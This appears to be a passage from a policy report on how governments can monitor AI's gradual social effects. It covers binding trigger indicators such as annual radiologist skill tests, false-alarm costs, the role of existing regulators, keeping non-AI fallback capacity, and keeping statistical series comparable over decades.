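| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Indicator | The average share of cancers that radiologists find, without AI, in a test on old scans with known results. Every radiologist takes the test each January, using scans they have not seen before |
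| Baseline | 75%, the average from before the software arrived |
| Threshold | 73% or less |
| Who measures | The national statistics office, which picks the scans by lottery and takes no money from clinics or software suppliers |
| Who must respond | The health-care regulator |
| Deadlines | The statistics office publishes the result by 1 March. If it meets the threshold, the regulator opens an investigation within 14 days and publishes its findings within 90 days |
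| Required steps | Check whether the scans were unusually hard, compare heavy and light users of the software, and test a new sample |
| Permitted actions | Require regular practice without AI, delay new installations, or change how the software shows its results. The regulator may suspend the software only if it can show that patients would be safer without it |
| If the regulator takes no action | It must publish its reasons, and patients' groups can challenge them in court |
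| Changing the terms | Only before the year's test, with a published explanation |

Because the test uses old scans, a change in the kind of patients who attend can't affect the result, whereas it may have done so in the Polish colonoscopy study.

The rule about changes allows thresholds to be updated while keeping them binding. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends thresholds that are easy to update, because technology changes. But if the regulator could change the threshold after seeing the result, the trigger would not oblige it to act.

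Monitors need to be independent because they could otherwise lose money or reputation by reporting bad news. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) proposes monitoring AI in a way modelled on drug safety. Evaluators would be barred from depending financially on the organisations that use the systems, and their findings would go to sector regulators.

Other parts of that proposal are less suitable for diffuse effects. It would escalate findings by severity, so one very serious incident would lead to a response but many milder ones would not. That makes sense for dangerous malfunctions, but a diffuse effect consists almost entirely of mild cases. An indicator for a diffuse effect should therefore add up small changes across everyone.

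Triggers can also have several levels. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes a computer simulation in which a regulator's low, medium and high responses start at incident rates of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25. The regulator's options range from asking for voluntary commitments to imposing sanctions, and it must usually wait before intervening again. The simulation doesn't show which thresholds would work in real life, but a graded response lets a regulator start with a mild measure.

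### The cost of a false alarm

The threshold of 73% is a compromise between false alarms and missed effects. Suppose that chance gives the measured change a standard error of one percentage point, and that the decline officials fear is a fall of four points, from 75% to 71%. The probabilities of each mistake follow from the normal distribution:

| Threshold | Chance of a false alarm if skill has not changed | Chance of missing a four-point fall | Expected cost of mistakes per year |
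|---|---|---|---|
| 74% | 15.9% | 0.1% | £39,000 |
| 73% | 2.3% | 2.3% | £18,000 |
| 72% | 0.1% | 15.9% | £86,000 |

The last column depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a needless investigation costs £300,000. The cost of a missed effect depends on how many women have their scans read without AI, perhaps because their clinic's software has stopped working or it never had any. If there are 100,000 such women a year, and cancer is as common among them as in the Swedish figures, about 680 have cancer. If detection fell by four points, radiologists would find about 27 fewer cancers. If officials value finding each one at £100,000, missing the decline for a year costs £2.7 million.

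Officials also need a rough idea of how likely the decline is. If they put it at 20%, the expected cost is

0.8 × (chance of a false alarm) × £300,000 + 0.2 × (chance of a miss) × £2.7 million.

For a threshold of 73%, this gives about £5,500 for false alarms and £12,300 for misses. That threshold would still be the cheapest of the three even if the chance of a decline were only 2% rather than 20%.

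More generally, let *F* be the cost of a needless investigation and *M* the cost of a missed effect. An investigation is worthwhile once the probability of a real effect exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*). With these figures, the threshold is 10%, far below the certainty most people would want before banning anything. Officials can therefore investigate early without claiming to know that AI has done harm.

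The calculation is very different if the trigger switches the software off automatically. At the rates in the Swedish trial, screening half a million women without AI during a six-month suspension would find about 700 fewer cancers. On the same valuation, a false alarm would cost up to £70 million. Suspension after a correct alarm would do even more harm, because radiologists would have become less able to work without the software. The trigger therefore requires an investigation and restricts suspension.

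The money values are invented, and real officials would disagree about them, but writing them down lets critics see which assumption they dispute. Costs grow with the number of triggers, so a country with many triggers should budget for investigating false alarms.

### Are existing regulators enough?

The radiology trigger needs no new AI agency, since it relies on a statistics office and a health-care regulator. One could reasonably argue the same of every effect of AI worth monitoring. A patient with a missed cancer needs the health service to do better, whether the cause was software or a tired doctor. A health regulator already knows how often radiologists make mistakes and has legal powers over clinics. A new agency would have to learn medicine, lending and recruitment at once, and it might blame AI for problems that long predate it.

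Statistics offices are also well placed to monitor AI's effects because they have long records, experience protecting people's privacy and, in some countries, the power to require answers. The US Census Bureau already asks firms about AI every two weeks. Stein and colleagues give two British examples that could serve as models. The statistics office receives combined data from payment companies, and the financial regulator tracks how often payment services are working.

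For effects within a single sector, this argument is mostly right. A new agency would add delay, and the existing regulator would probably still have to carry out any decision. The argument is weaker where existing statistics measure the wrong thing. In Liu's example, robots take over moving goods in a warehouse while people continue to pick and pack them. Employment figures show the same workers in the same occupation, although their tasks, pace and hours may have changed.

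Monitoring is also difficult because the company that controls a model may be far from where its effects appear. A health-care regulator can inspect a clinic but may have no power over the supplier that changed the model the clinic uses. A regulator's remit can shrink too, as happened when the American consumer finance agency stopped testing lending for disparate impact.

Some effects are too small for any one organization to detect. Suppose ten public services use the same language model to help decide applications, and they approve 50% of applications from native speakers but 48% of equally good ones from people writing in a second language. If each service handles 500 applications from each group a year, the standard error of the difference is 3.2 percentage points, so no service could distinguish the two-point gap from chance using its own records for the year. If the services pooled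 their records, the standard error would fall to one point, and the gap would be just large enough to detect.

Other effects are not clearly any regulator's responsibility. The UN panel estimates that at least 24% of American adults use chatbots for therapy or companionship. A medical regulator may decide that a general chatbot isn't a medical device, and a consumer regulator may find no faulty product. If people gradually stopped confiding in their friends, no regulator would have a clear duty to find out.

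A small central office could deal with these gaps and leave the rest to existing regulators. It would assign each indicator to a regulator, pool records from different sectors and take responsibility for effects that nobody else covered. It would also need the power to obtain data from companies that supply models. Whittlestone and Clark suggest a similar network of government and academic experts with a central team, or, more cheaply, extra money for teams that already do related work. The office could still become the isolated "measurement body" they warned about, so its indicators should have triggers that require other parts of government to act.

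### Keeping a usable alternative

A regulator may have all the powers it needs and still be unable to use them. Suppose a benefits office uses AI to decide 10,000 claims a week, and its remaining staff could handle only 3,000 by hand. An investigation finds that the software wrongly refuses 200 claimants a week. Suspending it for four weeks would prevent about 800 wrongful refusals but leave 28,000 claims unprocessed, so most regulators would let the faulty software keep running.

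Oversight therefore requires a usable alternative to the system being overseen. The benefits office needs staff who can still decide claims, written procedures that don't assume the software is available, and records that another system can read. It should write some of these conditions into its contract, along with a right to keep using the previous version of a model if a new one causes trouble. It should also practise working without the software for a few days each year, because its backup plan may not work if nobody has tried it.

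Spare capacity costs money. If deciding a claim costs £40 by hand and £5 with AI, handling 1,000 of 10,000 weekly claims by hand adds £35,000 a week, or about £1.8 million a year. That would keep some staff in practice and provide a comparison group, but it would still leave far too little capacity to handle all 10,000 claims by hand.

Many countries have fewer options than this office. The UN panel notes that most of them depend on AI systems that they can't build, inspect or fully adapt to local conditions. Open-weight models partly reduce this dependence, because a government can keep running its own copy if the supplier withdraws or changes the product. But the same feature limits regulators, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, as Bengio and colleagues point out.

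The alternative doesn't always have to replace the whole system. If the benefits software refuses 2,000 of the 10,000 claims a week, the staff who can handle 3,000 by hand have time to check every refusal. The regulator could let the software keep approving claims but require a person to make the decision whenever a claim is refused. Claimants would get their money on time, and staff could correct most of the 200 wrongful refusals if they still had the skill and confidence to overrule the software.

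## Keeping the measurements going for decades

Testing radiologists on old scans every January could reveal a slow loss of skill, if the test still measures the same thing after twenty years. Few measurements last that long unchanged. Officials reword questions, companies shut down tools and governments cut budgets. Words can also change meaning while the questionnaire stays the same. Any of these can hide a real change in society or make it look as if one has happened when it hasn't.

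### When the question changes

The Census Bureau's survey of American businesses had a series break in November 2025, when the Bureau broadened its question about AI from use in making products or providing services to use in any part of the business. Under the old wording, the share of firms using AI rose from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to the Economic Innovation Group. Under the new wording, the share was 17.3%.

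Very little of that jump was real growth. Poleg's *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed* estimates that use had been growing by about 4.4 percentage points a year under the old wording. The last reading from the old question was for 5 October and the new question started on 17 November, so growth at that rate would explain about half a percentage point. The rest came mostly from firms that used AI for tasks such as marketing or accounting.

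The new question is better, but joining the two series would make it look as if AI use had more than quadrupled between early 2024 and May 2026, from 4.6% to 19.8%. A fair comparison needs an estimate of how firms would have answered the new question in early 2024. Adding the 7.3-point jump to the old figure gives 11.9%, which implies 1.7-fold growth. Multiplying the old figure by 1.73 gives 8.0%, which implies 2.5-fold growth. One reading on each side of the break isn't enough to tell which method is right.

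The jump also differed between industries, at 47% for professional services and 159% for manufacturing (Allen, 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*). Multiplying manufacturers' old rate of about 4.7% by the national factor of 1.73 would give 8%, but their rate under the new question was 12%.

An estimate based on European data was even less accurate. In Europe, about five times as many firms use AI for any purpose as use it in production. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) calculates that this ratio would have predicted an American rate of 45% in October 2025, compared with the 17% measured with the new question.

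The Bureau could have linked the old and new results by asking both questions for a year, each to a different random group of firms. Any difference between the groups, beyond chance, would then come from the wording. A year of paired results could also show whether to convert old figures to new ones by adding a fixed number of points or multiplying by a fixed ratio. For example, if the old wording gave 10% and the new wording about 17%, the gap would be 7 points, or a ratio of 1.7. If use under the old wording then rose to 14%, adding would predict about 21% under the new wording and multiplying about 24%.

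The second group does not need to be large. *Quality procedures for survey transitions* (van den Brakel, Smith and Compton, 2008) gives a formula for its size. If 20,000 firms answer the old question, roughly the number that responded to each round in late 2025, about 1,900 answering the new one would give an 80% chance of detecting a two-point break. Detecting a one-point break would take about 10,900 firms, and a separate bridge for each industry would take more.

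### When the parallel run misleads

American labour statisticians found in 1994 that running old and new surveys side by side can itself give the wrong answer. They were replacing a questionnaire, with wording from 1967, that had interviewers ask anyone who appeared to be a homemaker whether they had spent most of last week "keeping house or something else". From July 1992, officials tried the new questionnaire on a separate sample of 12,000 households while the main survey of 60,000 continued with the old one (Polivka and Miller, 1998, *The CPS after the Redesign*). The results wrongly suggested that the new questions would raise the unemployment rate by half a percentage point.

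In January 1994 officials swapped the questionnaires, so the main survey used the new questions and the smaller sample used the old ones. If the new questions raised measured unemployment, the smaller sample should then have shown a lower rate than the main survey. Its rate stayed higher, probably because of something about the sample or its interviewers.

The swap separates the two effects. Let *m* be the effect of the new questionnaire and *s* the effect of everything else that differs between the samples. The gap between the samples is *s* + *m* before the swap and *s* − *m* after it, so *m* is half the difference between the two gaps. If the gap were 0.5 points both times, *m* would be zero and *s* would be 0.5.

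After a fuller analysis, Polivka and Miller found no statistically significant effect on the total unemployment rate, but the new questions raised the measured employment rate for women and lowered it for men. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1994) has kept its article with the first estimates online and added a note that some of them proved inaccurate. This is good practice because people who used the early figures can find out what was wrong with them.

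### Signals that drift

Google Flu Trends used people's searches to estimate how many Americans were visiting a doctor with flu-like symptoms. Google's engineers had tested 50 million search terms to find those that best matched 1,152 data points from official flu reports. With so many candidates, some terms matched only because they were popular in winter. The engineers removed searches about high-school basketball for this reason, but the system still missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began outside the usual flu season.

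Google revised Flu Trends, its tool for estimating flu levels from searches, in 2009, and the tool later began to overestimate. Its estimates were more than 50% too high in the 2011–2012 season, and at one point in the next season they were more than double the official figures. Between August 2011 and September 2013, they were too high in 100 of 108 weeks.

Press coverage of flu probably contributed, but it can't easily explain two years of errors in the same direction. Google's changes to its search engine are a more likely cause. In June 2011 Google began suggesting additional search terms, and by February 2012 it was offering possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Both changes could have led people to search for flu treatments more often even if no more of them were ill.

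The errors were all in the same direction, which was a warning sign because an unbiased estimate should be too high about as often as it is too low. Anyone could have noticed this by comparing the estimates with the official reports, which usually came out two weeks later. The remedy was to keep using those reports. In a test on later data, the average error was 0.49 percentage points for Google's estimates, 0.31 for a projection from older official reports, and 0.23 for a combination of the two.

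Records of chatbot use could drift in the same way. If a company added a button that invited users to talk about their day, emotional conversations would increase even if nobody had become lonelier. A monitor should log product changes alongside the data and check the trend against a regular survey of the public.

Survey questions also change meaning over time. Americans once used "layoff" mostly for a temporary loss of work, but by the late 1980s most used it for a permanent one, so they were answering the same question differently. The meaning of "AI" is at least as likely to change. Questions about specific actions, such as asking a computer to draft a letter, should keep their meaning longer, and interviewers can check every few years how people understand them.

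### When a company withdraws the data

CrowdTangle was a tool from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, for following public posts. Researchers and journalists used it to see how misinformation spread (Ortutay, 2024). Meta closed it on 14 August 2024 despite their protests.

Users had three years of warning that CrowdTangle would close. *A First Look at Meta's New Content Library and Content Library API* (Social Media Lab, 2024) reports that Meta disbanded the team behind the tool and stopped accepting new users in 2021. The replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open only to academics and some non-profit organisations. *Meta has pulled the plug on CrowdTangle* (Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2024) reports that even organisations likely to qualify had faced long delays, and that users may publish graphs and tables but no personal data.

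Reddit restricted access to its data in April 2023. Lofgren (2024), a member of the US Congress, told the company that the change was aimed at AI companies but had also affected many research tools and archives. Researchers lost official access to Pushshift, an archive that went back to Reddit's beginnings. In an article in Fast Company Middle East, Cornell researchers described waiting months for a reply to their access request, until they found a personal contact at the company.

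Researchers' access to data is improving in Europe. In August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT and Reddit to the services covered by the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Researchers who qualify should therefore be able to request data from both the chatbot and a forum where people discuss it. The Commission had to classify ChatGPT as a search engine because the Act has no category for AI platforms (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*).

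This right could still weaken. In July the Commission approved X's plan to comply with the Act, as MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports. But the US government has since said it will join the legal challenge to X's €120 million fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

Monitors should treat any access that depends on a company as temporary, and start looking for a second source when the company stops admitting new users or fixing faults. Saving copies of the data would protect against losing access, but the company's terms may forbid it. TikTok, for example, requires researchers to refresh their data regularly and delete anything no longer accessible, according to notes on *The post-API age of social media data access*. Even under such terms, monitors can usually keep daily counts in fixed categories,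 which preserve the trend.

### Indicators that become targets

Long-running indicators are especially vulnerable to Goodhart's law, because people have years to learn what raises them. Figures on AI use may already be affected. Allen suggests that employees may once have hidden their use of AI because employers worried about security, while senior managers may now feel pressure to report it as a sign of efficiency. Such a shift would make AI use appear to grow faster than it did, even if the survey question stayed the same.

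As an invented example, suppose a benefits office uses AI to recommend decisions on 10,000 claims a week. Staff have 300 hours to review the recommendations, and the government sets a target of reviewing 90% of them:

| | Before the target | After the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claims reviewed by a person | 2,000 (20%) | 9,000 (90%) |
| Average time per review | 9 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Mistakes corrected | 160 | 90 |

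The share of claims reviewed was a reasonable sign of human oversight while staff chose which claims needed attention. Once that share became a target, staff met it by reading each claim less carefully. The share rose by 70 percentage points, but the number of mistakes they corrected fell by almost half.

A target that improves while related measures stay the same or get worse is a sign of trouble. The number of corrections would be a poor replacement, since staff could increase it by overruling sound recommendations. The office could instead have an independent team decide 200 randomly chosen claims again each month, without seeing the original decisions. Nobody's pay or promotion should depend on the result, and staff shouldn't know which claims the team will choose. A test that can trigger an investigation creates a similar temptation, because a clinic may coach its radiologists for the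 test to avoid being investigated.

### Each generation's idea of normal

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described the *shifting baseline syndrome*. Each generation of fisheries scientists tended to treat the fish stocks from the start of their careers as normal and measure later losses from there. As older scientists retired, the profession forgot how plentiful fish had once been.

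The same thing can happen to people's expectations of services. Suppose people answer every enquiry to a council in 2025, and AI takes over one percentage point more each year. In 2065 people answer 60%. A 43-year-old that year turned 18 in 2040, when the figure was 85%, so she has seen it fall by 25 points. In 2085 the figure is 40%, but a 43-year-old then remembers 65% and has also seen a fall of 25 points. If satisfaction depends on how far the figure has fallen since a person turned 18, a survey of 43-year-olds will give the same result in both years, although the share of enquiries that people answer has fallen by a third.

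Satisfaction could also stay level because the AI has become good enough that nobody misses the staff. To tell these explanations apart, a monitor needs measurements that don't depend on respondents' memories.

One option is a fixed test. Every five years, a school system could ask a sample of 15-year-olds to plan the same essays without AI, under the same conditions. The tasks will eventually leak or look old-fashioned, so examiners should replace only some of them at a time. If the same pupils average 70% on the old tasks and 64% on the new ones, the new ones are about six points harder, and the examiners can adjust for that.

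Another is an archived sample. The council could store 500 of its replies from 2026, with private details removed. In 2046 judges could rate them alongside 500 new ones, without knowing which were which. The researchers would have to remove dates and other clues to a letter's age. The judges would apply the same standards to both sets, but these would be the standards of 2046, and a reply that seems cold then may have seemed polite in 2026. Keeping the ratings that people gave in 2026 would help to show how much standards had changed.

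### Paying for continuity

Changing a survey carefully costs extra, and budgets often don't allow for it. In the 1980s American officials tested improvements to their labour survey but, according to Polivka and Miller, did not adopt them because they had no money for a large overlap between the old and new versions. They kept using the old questionnaire until 1994.

Dutch officials ended one crime survey in 2004 for budgetary reasons, before its replacement started in 2005. Van den Brakel and colleagues therefore had to use earlier trends to estimate how much the change of survey had shifted the results. In one version of their model, an extra year of data moved that estimate from 3.2 to 5.1 offences per 100 people. For a Dutch travel survey, by contrast, the transport ministry helped pay to run the old and new surveys side by side for a full year.

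In the United States, official statistics on business use of AI are unusually frequent and detailed, but their future is uncertain. The U.S. Census Bureau's filing for the *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* shows that in May 2025 the White House budget office approved the survey for three years. A thirty-year record would need ten approvals of that length. A government shutdown in autumn 2025 also interrupted federal statistics. Officials never collected household survey data for October, so the country has no official unemployment rate for that month.

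The political independence of statistical agencies is also under strain. In August 2025, President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it published weak job figures. Even if the bureau's figures remain accurate, people may trust them less if they think officials can be fired over unwelcome results.

Late releases, shrinking samples and falling response rates are early signs that a survey is in decline. Response to the Dutch travel survey had dropped to about 55% before a redesign raised it above 70%. A government can protect a long record by funding it for ten years at a time, setting aside money from the start for overlaps between old and new methods, fixing publication dates in advance, and allowing the chief statistician to be dismissed only for misconduct. A university archive in another country could hold copies of the questions, methods and anonymised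 data. A future parliament could still stop paying, so the most important indicators should also be the cheapest to continue.

### Changing or retiring an indicator

Van den Brakel and colleagues recommend testing a change, estimating its effect and publishing a full account of it. For indicators of AI's effects, a monitor could adopt these rules:

1. **Give notice.** Tell users why the indicator needs to change before anyone sees results from the new version.
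2. **Finish the new version first.** Pilot the questions, then freeze them. If they change during the overlap, it will no longer measure a single break.
3. **Run both versions together.** Assign people at random, for at least a year if the indicator varies with the seasons, and swap the groups partway through.
4. **Keep two separate series.** Publish the bridge between them with its margin of error, and never overwrite the original figures.
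5. **Convert any trigger before the next result.** Use the bridge to restate its threshold on the new scale.
6. **Retire an indicator with instructions for reviving it.** Archive the questions, code, test materials and individual records, where privacy allows, along with the reason for stopping.
7. **Repeat the old version occasionally.** Asking 2,000 people the retired questions once every ten years costs little, and it can show whether the bridge still holds.
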